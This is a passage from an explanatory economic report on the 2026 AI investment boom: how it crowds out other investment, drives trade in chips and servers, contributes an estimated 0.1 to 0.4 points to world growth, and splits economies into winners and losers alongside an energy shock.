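AI projects add less to growth if they take workers, electricity or credit that others would have used, which economists call crowding out. If the electrician who wires a data center would otherwise have wired a factory for the same pay, the data center job adds nothing to GDP. Crowding out is strongest when few workers and little equipment are idle.

*IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报, reports that IMF staff saw signs of strain by October 2026. Spending on semiconductors, data centers, power generation and cooling had raised demand for machinery, construction, land, energy and skilled workers before AI had brought broad gains in productivity, so it was adding to inflation.

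Competition for workers is clearest in construction. Baker cites widespread reports that American businesses could not find construction workers, a shortage that deportations have made worse. Investment in buildings and other structures, excluding data centers, has been falling since the start of 2025, and real spending on equipment unrelated to AI has barely grown in two years. AI projects may have crowded out this investment, but high interest rates or weak demand could also be the cause. Total business investment still grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the first estimate for the third quarter, so AI projects have clearly not displaced an equal amount of other investment.

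Imported hardware limits this competition for workers, because building a server in Taiwan takes no workers from American building sites. The parts of the boom that add most to US GDP, such as construction, are also the most likely to draw workers away from other American projects.

Home building fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same first estimate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to data centers squeezing out housing, while Baker attributes it to higher mortgage rates. Mortgage rates had risen more than a percentage point in a year, but Baker notes that most of the increase came in September and October. That is too late to explain much of the third-quarter fall. Housing had also been weak for well over a year. Competition for builders may be part of the reason, but housing would be weak even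 without AI if buyers could not afford the homes.

Shortages of chips and electricity affect a wider group of buyers. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI processors, to last until at least the end of 2027. Data centers' electricity use worldwide grew by 17% in 2025, and the agency expects it to roughly double by 2030, to about 3% of world demand. Aykut and colleagues warn that data centers may compete with households and small firms for reliable power where grids are weak. They cite an estimate that AI data centers alone could raise retail electricity prices by 8–9% by 2030 if grids and renewable energy fail to keep up.

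The IEA notes that where power stations have spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower electricity prices by sharing the system's fixed costs. Governments can also decide who pays for new power lines. Texas makes large users contribute to the cost of expanding the grid, and Oregon has created a separate tariff category for large users to protect households.

The effect of AI spending on credit is harder to assess. Technology companies increasingly borrow to build data centers, and the Boston College economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker doubts the common view that AI spending caused most of the rise, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher.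 The two explanations overlap if the Federal Reserve keeps rates high partly because AI spending adds to inflation.

Adrian and Gourinchas warned in January that continued technology investment could raise interest rates around the world, leaving less room for government spending in countries that have no part in the boom.

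## Why has AI hardware pushed up world trade?

The United States imports much of the hardware in its data centers, so American AI spending soon raises other countries' exports. Tenreyro said at the Bangkok briefing that the spread of AI had strongly raised demand, lifting both prices and activity, especially in trade and investment, ThaiPublica reported. She also named AI investment and trade in AI equipment among the main drivers of world growth, according to *國際貨幣基金組織：人工智能相關商品貿易支撐中國增長* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

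Few forecasters expected trade to do well in a year when war closed one of the world's main shipping lanes. In March, economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees trade rules between its members, predicted 1.9% growth in the volume of goods trade in 2026. In October they raised their forecast to 3.9% (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*). Georgieva told delegates in Bangkok that trade had "flown around all obstacles", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

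The forecasts below all exclude the effect of price changes, but they cover different things. The World Bank figures are from its *Global trade growth in 2026*, published in December. The figure from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, is from 潘 (2026), *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量*, an article in Yicai.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
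| WTO, March | Goods | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| WTO, October | Goods | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| UNCTAD, October | Goods and services | About 4% | – |
| World Bank, December | Goods and services | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The World Bank expects goods trade to grow by more than 5% in 2026, well above the WTO's figure. Services trade has done worse because expensive fuel and disruption at major airports have discouraged travel. Using the median of five institutions' forecasts, including the IMF's, the World Bank also calculates that total trade in 2026 will be about 3% above its 2010–24 trend.

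### From chip design to data center

An AI server begins as a chip design, usually an American one. Engineers at Nvidia, or at cloud companies that develop their own processors, plan how to fit billions of tiny switches on a piece of silicon. The design crosses borders as a computer file, so it is not counted in goods trade.

TSMC then makes most of the advanced processors in Taiwan, printing the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer over several months. It depends on foreign machines. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, which project the patterns with light, and Japanese and American firms supply much of the other equipment.

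A processor needs fast memory close by so that it spends less time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. All three companies stack memory chips and connect the layers with thousands of vertical wires.

The next step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base so that data travels only a few millimeters between them. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan. Malaysia is a major center for packaging and testing simpler chips, which a server also needs for jobs such as managing power.

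Companies such as Foxconn then put the packaged chips onto circuit boards and add power supplies, network cards and cooling. The largest server assemblers are Taiwanese, but they also have factories in Mexico, Thailand, China and the United States. The finished servers, often mounted in racks, go to data centers, mostly in the United States and China.

In July, the IMF named South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand as the top exporters of AI hardware, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). These four economies beat the IMF's first-quarter growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

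### A few sellers and two main buyers

Ordinary trade statistics count a component every time it crosses a border. In the earlier example, Korea sold $25 of memory to Taiwan, which built it into $70 of hardware for an American buyer. Total exports were $95, although the buyer received only $70 of hardware. If Taiwan had sent the hardware to Mexico for final assembly before it went to the United States, the total would have been higher.

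IMF staff avoid this by measuring net trade, which is each economy's AI hardware exports minus its AI hardware imports. Korea's net exports are then $25 and Taiwan's are $45, which add up to the American buyer's $70 of net imports.

Taiwan and Korea supply 62% of the net trade in AI computing hardware, according to the October outlook as quoted by IANS. China and the United States took more than 75% of net imports in 2025. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, describes the products as computer chips and other AI-related equipment.

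China exports many electronic goods, but it is also among the buyers because it needs foreign chips and memory for its own data centers and for products it assembles. Georgieva said in early October that India, too, was a net importer of AI hardware and played a large part in building AI, 中国证券报 reported.

WTO figures show a similar pattern. East and Southeast Asia produced more than half of the growth in AI goods exports in the second quarter of 2026, and North America was the main source of import demand, according to another Yicai article, *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限？* (冯, 2026). 潘 reported that the WTO expects Asia's goods exports to grow by almost 10% in 2026 and Europe's to stagnate.

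Because so few economies are involved, a single change in demand can move total world trade. In the United States, servers and similar computers accounted for about three quarters of the 4% growth in goods imports in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown*. In China, higher imports of the same machines nearly offset a net fall in imports of everything else.

### Higher prices or more chips?

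The October outlook says net trade in AI hardware has risen "exponentially" as a share of world GDP, but that the rise came from "price effects rather than volumes", IANS reported.

Suppose a country exports 100 chips at $1 each in one year and 105 chips at $2 each in the next. The value of its exports rises by 110%, from $100 to $210, but the volume rises by only 5%. If world GDP grows by a few percent over the same year, chip exports will roughly double as a share of it, almost entirely because the price doubled.

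Real GDP records only the 5% increase in the number of chips. The exporting country is still much better off, because each chip now pays for more imports. If import prices have not changed, the 105 chips pay for more than twice as many foreign goods as the 100 chips did. Economists call a rise in a country's export prices relative to its import prices an improvement in the terms of trade.

Profits rise even faster than sales. If each chip costs $0.60 to make in both years, the manufacturer's profit goes from $40 to $147. That money adds to real GDP once workers, owners or the government spend it on local goods and services, even if the factory produces little more.

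Buyers spend 110% more but receive only 5% more chips. For the world as a whole, the higher price moves income from buyers to sellers, much as expensive oil does. But a few very profitable technology companies pay most of the extra cost of AI hardware, while expensive fuel raises costs for almost every household. Buyers of phones and laptops also pay some of the extra cost, because those products need memory too.

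Chip prices can rise quickly when orders jump because new factories take years to build and existing ones can add little output. Memory prices are especially exposed because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, and a manufacturer that moves production lines to it makes less ordinary memory, which then becomes scarce too.

The division between price and volume is less certain than the example suggests, because chips also get better. If a new processor costs twice as much as the old one and does twice the work, its price has doubled if statisticians count chips, but if they adjust for performance, the price is unchanged and the volume has doubled. Customs data often record only the value and the number or weight of goods, so improvements in chips can appear as price increases.

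### What the trade data show

WTO economists track what they call AI-enabling goods, which include semiconductors, electronic components, servers and lithography machines. The value of trade in these goods grew by 16% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 67% higher than a year earlier. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, said his team had expected growth to slow after a strong 2025, as the market became saturated.

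Staiger told Yicai that these goods made up less than 15% of goods trade but 47% of the growth in its value in the first half of 2026. The total value of goods trade rose by 15% over the same period, so AI goods contributed about 7 percentage points. 潘 reported that UNCTAD puts their contribution at 6.8 points, compared with 0.2 points a decade earlier. The consultancy Oxford Economics also estimates that AI accounts for about half of the growth in world trade, Yicai reported in September. These estimates probably rely on much of the same customs data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

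The WTO's 47% is the share of growth in the value of goods trade that came from AI goods. Many reports give it alongside the WTO's figure of 3.5% for growth in goods trade in the first half of the year. That figure measures volume, so the 47% doesn't apply to it. Value rose by 15% and volume by 3.5%, which means the average price of traded goods rose by about 11%. Expensive oil explains part of that increase.

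The same figures allow a rough check on the IMF's finding about prices. If 67% growth in trade in AI goods added 7 points to the total, AI goods must have made up about 10.5% of goods trade in the first half of 2025. The table shows how much of their growth could have come from volume, depending on how fast the volume of all other trade grew.

| Assumed volume growth in all other goods | Implied volume growth in AI goods | Implied price rise for AI goods |
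|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 25% |
| 1% | 25% | 34% |
| 2% | 16% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% | 55% |

Prices account for more of the AI boom than volumes do if other trade grew by more than about half a percent. That much growth seems likely, since the WTO's monthly indicators in July showed trade in cars and agricultural raw materials slightly above trend. If the whole 67% had been extra volume, all other trade would have had to shrink by about 4%.

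The IMF's finding therefore fits the WTO data, but the data are also consistent with a sizable rise in volume. AI goods supplied about 2.6 of the 3.5 percentage points of volume growth if other trade grew by 1%, but only 0.8 points if it grew by 3%. The WTO's list of goods is also broader than the IMF's and includes chips used in cars and phones.

Korea's growth is further evidence that higher prices were only part of the increase in trade. Its real GDP grew at an annualized 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, against an IMF forecast of 1.8%, as semiconductor exports outweighed the cost of imported energy, Axios reported. Higher chip prices alone would have raised Korean incomes immediately, but they would have raised real GDP only later, as people spent the extra income. Such a large jump in one quarter suggests factories also produced more chips or better ones.

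The WTO probably used a wider list of AI-related goods in its 2025 figures than in those it published a year later, so the rise in these goods' share of trade growth from 42% to 47% is weak evidence of a trend. Africanews' *World Trade Organization raises 2025 global trade growth forecast* (2025) gives the earlier figures as 42% of trade growth and 15% of world trade. If AI goods had started at 15% of world trade and then grown by 67%, far faster than trade as a whole, their share would have risen, but the later figure is below 15%. The growth rates for 2024 to 2026 are a better guide to how the boom has developed.

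### Tariffs, early orders and energy

AI is not the only reason trade held up. American tariffs have also rerouted goods, and a longer route can raise the trade figures without any extra production. Suppose a Chinese firm used to ship a $100 product straight to the United States, and now sends it to Vietnam, where another firm adds $20 of work before exporting it. Recorded exports rise from $100 to $220, although the two firms together have produced only $20 more.

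Staiger sees in the WTO's data that trade between some pairs of countries fell, partly because of tariffs, but those countries traded more with others, so this did little to reduce the world total. A box in the IMF's October outlook, "Where Did Displaced Trade Go?", looks at the same shift, covering the new destinations by region and for selected sectors.

Rerouting helps explain why tariffs did not cause a slump. It less convincingly explains why trade sped up in 2026, because tariffs changed little that year. The US Supreme Court struck down some of them, but the government replaced them within days. In March, WTO economists considered adding a tariff scenario to their forecasts but decided the overall tariff level had not changed enough to need one. Some AI hardware has probably taken longer routes, which would inflate the WTO's figures for AI goods. The IMF's net measure largely avoids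 that problem.

Early ordering in 2025 reduced trade growth in the first months of 2026. The volume of goods trade grew by 4.6% in 2025, partly because companies rushed to import before tariffs rose, according to eTrade for all, an international partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries. North American goods imports were so high in early 2025 that they were 10.6% lower a year later. They recovered in the second quarter of 2026, when they were 5.3% higher than a year before. The WTO expects growth of only 1.4% for the whole year, although demand has been much stronger since the spring.

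The war raised the value of trade by pushing up oil prices, but it reduced the volume. Keaten reported that Middle Eastern exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 47% in the first half of 2026, and that the region's crude exports fell by almost a quarter. Other suppliers filled much of the gap, so world exports fell by only about 1% for liquefied natural gas and about 6% for crude.

Trade had also been recovering before AI hardware became important. According to the World Bank, it grew by 0.3% in 2023, when demand for goods was weak, and by 4.1% in 2024. AI goods were then less than a tenth of goods trade, so their 16% growth added at most about 1.5 points to the growth in its value. Most of that year's recovery must have come from other products. The case for AI as the main cause is much stronger for 2026, when AI goods grew four times as fast and early orders no longer boosted trade.

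AI goods will probably add less to trade growth in 2027, because they will be growing from a much higher level. Market analysts cited by the WTO expect AI capital spending to rise 10% to 20% that year. If AI goods make up about 15% of trade and their value grows at the same pace, they would add 1.5 to 3 percentage points to growth in the value of goods trade, compared with 7 points in the first half of 2026. Staiger saw no sign of a slowdown by October, when surveys still showed new orders at technology firms growing strongly in Asia, Europe and the United States.

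## How much of global growth does AI investment account for?

AI hardware accounts for much of the growth in trade in 2026. Experts and policymakers at the Bangkok meetings also called the AI boom a key driver of overall economic growth, according to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). On October 12, Georgieva said strong investment in AI infrastructure was keeping world growth at around 3%, as Shalal and Wee (2026) reported in *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*.

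IMF staff appear not to have published a single figure for AI's contribution to global growth. They did publish one for energy, estimating that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points after markets adjusted. Two of the more detailed press accounts of the October outlook, by 中国证券报 and by 김 (2026) in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향*, give no equivalent for AI. *Resilient?* (2026), by the economist Michael Roberts, quotes at length the staff's explanation of why the world economy held up. The staff first credit the adjustment of energy markets, then write that the AI investment boom "boosted global activity and supported international trade", without saying by how much.

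### What the IMF's claim rests on

The IMF bases its case on trade and supply-chain data, its staff's forecast revisions, and the pattern of growth across countries. Xinhua reported that the strongest performers in 2026 had little exposure to the energy shock and close ties to the AI hardware supply chain. Energy importers outside that supply chain faced higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes.

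This pattern is good evidence that AI affected which countries grew, but it doesn't show AI's total effect on world growth, because comparing countries reveals only the effects that differ between them. Suppose Korea grows 2 percentage points faster than a similar country that makes no chips. If the boom also raised interest rates everywhere and took 0.2 points off growth in both countries, the gap would still be 2 points.

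The IMF's Georgieva told the India AI Impact Summit that AI could raise world growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points a year, according to South Asian Herald (2026). That figure is a possible future gain from higher productivity, not the missing estimate of how much AI investment contributes to growth. In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), the World Bank separates the effects of productivity and investment, and expects AI to raise growth in the near term mainly through investment.

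Economists can estimate AI investment's contribution to global growth in four main ways: adding up the spending, tracing value added through supply chains, studying forecast revisions, or simulating a world without the boom.

### Adding up the spending

The most direct way to estimate AI investment's contribution to growth is to take the rise in AI investment over a year, subtract the rise in imports of AI equipment, and divide the result by the previous year's GDP. For the United States, this estimate depends heavily on the imports.

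Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in September 2025 that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of its growth. The rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%. His widely quoted calculation did not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, took imports into account and said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Chinn's comparison of investment and imports suggests a similar result for the third quarter of 2026.

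The low estimates are the better guide to AI's direct effect on American output, because GDP excludes what foreign factories produce. These figures are all approximate, because statistical offices have no category for AI investment and economists use the nearest ones available. Furman's categories include office laptops and payroll software but leave out data center buildings.

The world has no net imports to subtract, so American AI investment could add a good deal to world growth even if it added nothing to US growth.

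The four largest American spenders plan to raise their capital spending by up to $330 billion in 2026, or about 0.28% of world GDP, which is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates. If every extra dollar bought extra output, these companies would add about 0.28 percentage points to world growth, roughly a tenth of the total. The same rough calculation for 2025 gives just under 0.2 points.

The calculation treats all the extra spending as AI investment and ignores price increases. It also uses market exchange rates, while the IMF's headline growth rate weights countries by GDP at purchasing power parity. The table uses illustrative assumptions to show how much each of these could change the result.

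| Adjustment | Assumption | Contribution to world growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.28 points |
| Higher prices | Equipment and construction cost 10% more than in 2025 | 0.22 points |
| Spending unrelated to AI | 15% of the increase goes to warehouses, satellites and other projects | 0.23 points |
| Country weights | Half the value added is American and half comes from economies such as Korea | 0.22 points |
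| All three | – | 0.15 points |

The United States produces about 26% of world GDP at market exchange rates but only about 15% at purchasing power parity, which the IMF uses to weight countries in its world average. A dollar of extra American output counts for little more than half as much in that average as it would at market exchange rates. Korea's share is about the same on both measures. If all the value added were American, the change in weights alone would cut the estimate from 0.28 points to 0.16.

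Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. The four companies' totals leave out Chinese technology firms, independent data center developers, smaller American cloud companies and the utilities that connect new sites to the grid. If these others raised their spending by half as much as the four companies did, the adjusted figure of 0.15 points would become 0.22. Applying the multiplier of 1.5 from the electrician and roofer example would bring it to about 0.33, and accounting for displaced investment would reduce it again. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the original 0.28 points, though an estimate several times larger would need strong evidence of indirect effects.

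### Tracing value added through the supply chain

Economists use input–output tables to trace where output comes from, which total spending does not show. These tables record how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry.

Suppose Taiwan exports an extra $100 of servers. Its manufacturers buy $40 of parts from Malaysia, and the Malaysian factories buy $10 of copper from Chile. Value added rises by $60 in Taiwan, $30 in Malaysia and $10 in Chile.

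Real supply chains have thousands of links, and some of them loop back, as when Taiwan's chips go into the machines that make Malaysia's parts. Economists handle this with a matrix, A, which lists the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output. If e is the list of extra exports, then Ae is the list of inputs needed to make them, A²e is the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. The total output required is

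e + Ae + A²e + … = (I − A)⁻¹e

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its share of value added gives the gain in each country.

A chart in the October outlook, "Value-Added Spillovers from Technology Exports from Korea and Taiwan Province of China", shows how value added spreads from the two largest suppliers of AI hardware. According to 김, IMF staff found that when the two economies export more computers, electronics and optical products, value added also rises in nearby manufacturing hubs and in countries that export raw materials. 김 does not give the size of these gains.

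The finding helps explain why the boom reaches countries that few people associate with AI. A mine can gain from a data center on another continent without selling anything to its owner. The finding also supports the idea that Korea's and Taiwan's growth understates the boom's effect on the world economy.

But even with the amounts filled in, the chart can't provide the missing world figure. It starts from exports of all electronics and optical products, including televisions, cameras and phones. Because those exports come from only two economies, it also leaves out American construction, American software and China's domestic suppliers.

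A standard input–output calculation also overstates spillovers when exports rise mainly because of prices, as the IMF found for AI hardware. The calculation assumes that firms buy inputs in fixed proportion to their sales. If Taiwan's server makers doubled their prices and sold the same number of servers, their exports would rise from $100 to $200. The calculation would then put Malaysia's sales at $80, although its factories would still be shipping the same $40 of parts.

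The IMF expects Korea's current account surplus, roughly what the country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad, to rise from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026, 김 reported. Such a large increase suggests that Korean firms are keeping much of the extra revenue rather than passing it on to foreign suppliers.

### Reading the forecast revisions

A forecast revision measures the effect of whatever surprised the forecasters. If stronger AI demand were the only surprise, the revision would equal AI's unexpected contribution to growth.

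Korea comes closest to this ideal case. The IMF raised its forecast for Korean growth in 2026 from 1.9% in April to 2.6% in July, and staff attributed the increase to strong AI hardware exports and investment. In October it raised the forecast again, to 3.3% (Jun 2026, *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%*). The staff judged that demand for chips outweighed the damage from the war. AI's effect on Korea must therefore be larger than the total revision of 1.4 points, which is net of the war's damage.

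The IMF sharply raised its forecast for Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth to 10.7%, the highest in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Focus Taiwan's *IMF sharply raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth forecast to 10.7%* (2026).

Korea and Taiwan are too small a part of the world economy for their growth to raise the global figure much. Korea produces about 1.6% of world GDP at purchasing power parity, so a revision of 1.4 points to its growth adds just over 0.02 points to world growth. Taiwan produces about 1%, so even its entire 10.7% growth adds only about 0.1 points.

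Revisions to the world forecast are harder to interpret because they combine the two forces the IMF wants to compare. For example, IMF staff cut the 2026 forecast by 0.1 percentage points between April and July because demand for AI products offset only part of the damage from the war, according to BOFIT (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

The separate estimate for energy provides a second rough check. In January, before the war, the IMF forecast 3.3% growth for 2026. Subtracting the 0.3 points lost to the closure of the strait gives 3.0%. The October forecast was 3.1%, so other changes added about 0.1 points, and stronger AI investment was probably one of them.

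That remainder understates AI's full contribution because the January forecast already assumed an AI investment boom. It reflects only AI investment beyond what the staff expected in January, along with the effects of all other unexpected developments. Starting from a different forecast changes the estimate, as the table shows.

| Starting point for 2026 growth | Forecast | After subtracting 0.3 points for energy | Gap to October's 3.1% |
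|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.3 points |
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 0.1 points |
| April 2026, under pre-war assumptions | 3.4% | 3.1% | 0.0 points |

The gap is smaller when the starting forecast is later. This would be expected if each forecast included more of the boom, but there was other news over the same months. The IMF's April 2026 outlook put the average US tariff rate about 5.3 percentage points below the level its staff had assumed in October 2025, so some of the 0.3-point gap in the first row must come from lower tariffs.

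IMF staff already knew that an AI boom was under way when they made the October 2025 forecast, so even that forecast does not show what growth would be without AI. The IMF's foreword to that edition warned that investors' high hopes for profits might be disappointed. A clean test would need a forecast that predates the boom but is otherwise up to date, and no such forecast exists.

The IMF rounds each of the three figures in the January calculation to a tenth of a point, so the true remainder could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.25 points.

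### Simulating a world without the boom

Economists can, in principle, use a model to make the comparison that the forecasts cannot provide. They run the model once with AI investment as it happened and once with less, and take the difference as the boom's contribution. A model can also include effects that simple addition misses. For example, if AI investment falls, central banks may cut interest rates, which encourages home building and other investment.

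The estimate of AI investment's share of global growth depends on what the economists assume would have happened without the AI boom. They could hold AI investment at its 2022 level, or let it grow with the rest of the economy. Amazon and Microsoft might have kept the money they spent on AI in the bank, built other things, or paid it to shareholders, who would have spent some of it. Share prices would also have been lower, but nobody knows by how much.

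The IMF's published scenarios model different cases. In January, Adrian and Gourinchas reported that AI could raise global activity in 2026 by 0.3% relative to the baseline. They also cited an October 2025 scenario in which a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter financial conditions lowered global growth by 0.4 percentage points. For the October 2026 outlook, the staff simulated higher returns on AI investment, with more construction and larger, earlier productivity gains than in the baseline. According to 中国证券报, world GDP in this scenario was 0.6% above the baseline by 2029, and China's was 0.7% above. Spread over three years, the world gain is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

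All three scenarios start from a baseline that already includes heavy AI spending, so they estimate the effects of a larger or smaller boom. Estimating the boom's total contribution would require comparing the baseline with a scenario that has no boom. The October simulation also combines extra investment with extra productivity, so the 0.6% can't be attributed to construction and equipment alone.

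Still, the scenarios give a sense of scale, since fairly large changes in the AI boom move world growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year in the IMF's models.

### Is AI's role overstated?

No critic needs to deny that AI investment raises output somewhere. The dispute is over how much growth would remain without it.

Growth accounting may credit AI with too much because it ignores the projects that AI investment crowds out. Furman made this point about his own 92% figure. He guessed that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other industries make up about half of the lost growth. On that guess, the 0.28 points from the four companies' spending would shrink to about 0.14. This offset may be smaller for the world than for the United States because part of the money pays for extra production in Asian chip factories, but high demand can cause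 shortages there too.

Another argument is that AI gets credit for growth that had several causes. In *Progress and peril*, part of its annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, says that easy financial conditions helped the world economy withstand higher tariffs before the war, as did strong AI investment and sentiment. The IMF also named several causes besides technology in its January forecast.

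Some of these causes are hard to separate from AI. Adrian and Gourinchas noted that rising share prices, supported by favorable financial conditions and strong earnings, had helped companies pay for new capital spending. Share prices rose partly because of expectations about AI, so some of the growth attributed to easy finance may also be attributable to AI.

Low estimates also miss some of AI's indirect effects. In August, Georgieva said that the boom was lifting corporate profits and consumer demand in the United States, according to Financial News (2026). Counts of servers and buildings exclude the extra spending by people whose shares have gained value. This omission is a fair objection to an estimate of zero for the United States, but it is weaker support for a very large world figure, because some of those profits come from customers who paid more for the same equipment, and share prices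 have also risen for other reasons.

Roberts, who writes as a Marxist economist, argues more broadly that the world economy is resilient but stagnant. He calculates from World Bank data that world growth averaged 4.4% a year before the financial crisis of 2008–09 and only 2.7% since the pandemic slump. He also notes that the United States is growing at just 2.3% even with record AI investment. But weak growth does not show that AI contributes little, since other forces may be holding the economy back. Roberts accepts that American growth would have been slower without AI investment.

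The size of AI investment can also make its contribution to growth seem larger than it is, because only the yearly rise in investment adds to growth. Georgieva said in October that AI investment would probably reach and exceed what was once spent on railways, electricity grids and telecommunications networks relative to GDP, according to IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026). That comparison concerns the level of investment, not its yearly rise.

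AI investment plausibly contributes between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points to global growth in 2026, based on company spending figures and the IMF's scenarios. This range is a judgment from rough calculations, and strong effects on consumer spending could push the true figure above it. The adjustment of energy markets, which the IMF credits with preventing a loss of 0.6 points, probably supported growth more than AI investment did.

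A contribution near the middle of that range would be similar in size to the remaining energy loss of 0.3 points. That would fit Georgieva's description to delegates in Bangkok, reported by Xinhua, of "two big opposing forces" acting on the world economy. It gives less support to the claim that AI investment is keeping growth at around 3%, because without 0.3 points from AI, the world economy would have grown by about 2.8% in 2026, which is also around 3%.

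## Which economies gain, and which fall behind?

AI investment adds only a few tenths of a percentage point to world growth, but it matters far more to the countries that make the hardware. In October, IMF staff wrote that war and technology had produced "a split global economy", IANS reported. According to the Associated Press, the staff described growth as "being reallocated across countries" depending on each country's exposure to the energy shock and to AI demand.

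Most economies therefore fall into groups according to whether they import more energy than they export and whether they supply or build AI infrastructure. The table uses these groups to sort some of the IMF's October forecasts for 2026 growth.

| | Supplies or builds AI infrastructure | Has little part in it |
|---|---|---|
| **Exports energy** | United States 2.3%, Malaysia 5.2% | Saudi Arabia −3.3%; Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar −10% or worse |
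| **Imports energy** | Taiwan 10.7%, Vietnam 8.4%, Korea 3.3% | Euro area 1.1%, India 7.0% |

Some economies sit near the borders. Malaysia, for example, exports liquefied natural gas but imports coal and oil.

### Energy exporters

The United States exports more energy than it imports, so the war has done it little direct harm. IMF staff also credited strong consumer spending, government support, easy credit, productivity and technology investment. They counted technology investment after subtracting its large import content, which helps explain why the United States, the largest builder of data centers, grows at a fairly ordinary 2.3%. The 2026 forecast has not changed since April, while the 2027 forecast has risen by 0.2 points, also to 2.3%.

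Energy exporters with little part in the AI boom have fared very differently depending on whether they could ship their oil and gas. Exporters outside the conflict region are selling the same amount of oil at higher prices. According to ThaiPublica, Tenreyro said these exporters were in a much better position, as were economies closely tied to AI.

The Gulf states have less oil to sell. In July, IMF staff expected Saudi Arabia's economy to grow by 1.7% in 2026. In October they forecast a 3.3% contraction, according to Xinhua, and expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by at least 10%. Saudi Arabia can send crude to the Red Sea by pipeline, which probably explains why its forecast contraction is smaller.

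High prices do not prevent such contractions, because real GDP excludes price changes. If oil makes up half of a country's output and the country produces 30% less of it, real GDP falls by 15% even if the rest of the economy holds steady. But if the oil price rises by 41%, the country's oil revenue barely changes (0.7 × 1.41 = 0.99). The fall in real GDP can therefore overstate the loss of income for exporters that still ship most of their oil. High prices help Qatar much less, because its gas has no other sea route.

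The IMF expects the Middle East and Central Asia to grow by 6.3% in 2027, the Associated Press reported. A country that shrank by 10% in 2026 and then grew by 6.3% in 2027 would still produce about 4% less than in 2025.

### Energy importers

Taiwan and Korea are among the year's biggest winners even though they import most of their energy. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to rise from 8.8% in 2025 to 10.7% in 2026, then fall to 4.3% in 2027. The slowdown would come after Taiwan's output had grown by a total of a fifth over two years. The IMF expects Korea's growth to rise from 1.1% to 3.3%, then ease to 2.8%.

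The IMF raised its growth forecast for Vietnam from 7.5% in July to 8.4% in October. It also raised its forecasts for Mexico and Thailand, which like Vietnam supply AI hardware, according to Lawder.

The euro area lacks a comparable boost. The IMF expects it to grow by 1.1% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027, with high energy prices and weak consumer confidence holding it back. Japan's forecast is 0.7% for both years. Japanese firms sell machinery to chipmakers, but those sales may be too small to lift the whole economy.

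Britain is a partial exception. It imports energy and makes little AI hardware, but the IMF forecast 1.3% growth for 2026, 0.5 percentage points more than in April. IMF staff still expected energy prices and long-term interest rates to weigh on spending in 2027.

### Why India does not fit

India imports most of its oil and exports few advanced chips, yet the IMF expects its economy to grow by 7.0% in both 2026 and 2027. IMF staff attributed this to "resilient domestic demand and robust services activity", IANS reported. They did not name India among the energy-importing emerging economies whose medium-term prospects had worsened.

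India's growth is less puzzling when compared with its own past. Energy and AI help explain why an economy speeds up or slows down, but its usual growth rate depends on other things, such as how fast its workforce grows and how far it has to catch up with richer countries. India grew by 7.7% the year before, according to The Nightly's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3 per cent* (2026), so it is slowing by 0.7 points, as one would expect of an energy importer. Korea is growing less than half as fast as India but has sped up by 2.2 points.

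The comparison does not fully explain India's growth forecast. In October the IMF raised it by 0.6 percentage points from July's 6.4%, because the economy had more momentum than the staff expected. They had also raised their assumed oil price for 2026 by about $7 a barrel, which on its own should have lowered the forecast.

### What it means that 32 economies supply 95% of growth

According to the October outlook, 32 economies account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press explains the calculation. Economists usually multiply each economy's growth rate by its share of world GDP to get its contribution in percentage points, then count how many of the largest contributions make up 95% of the total.

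With that method, contractions lower the count even if nothing changes in the economies that are growing. In this example, the world has five economies, and only economy E does worse in the second case.

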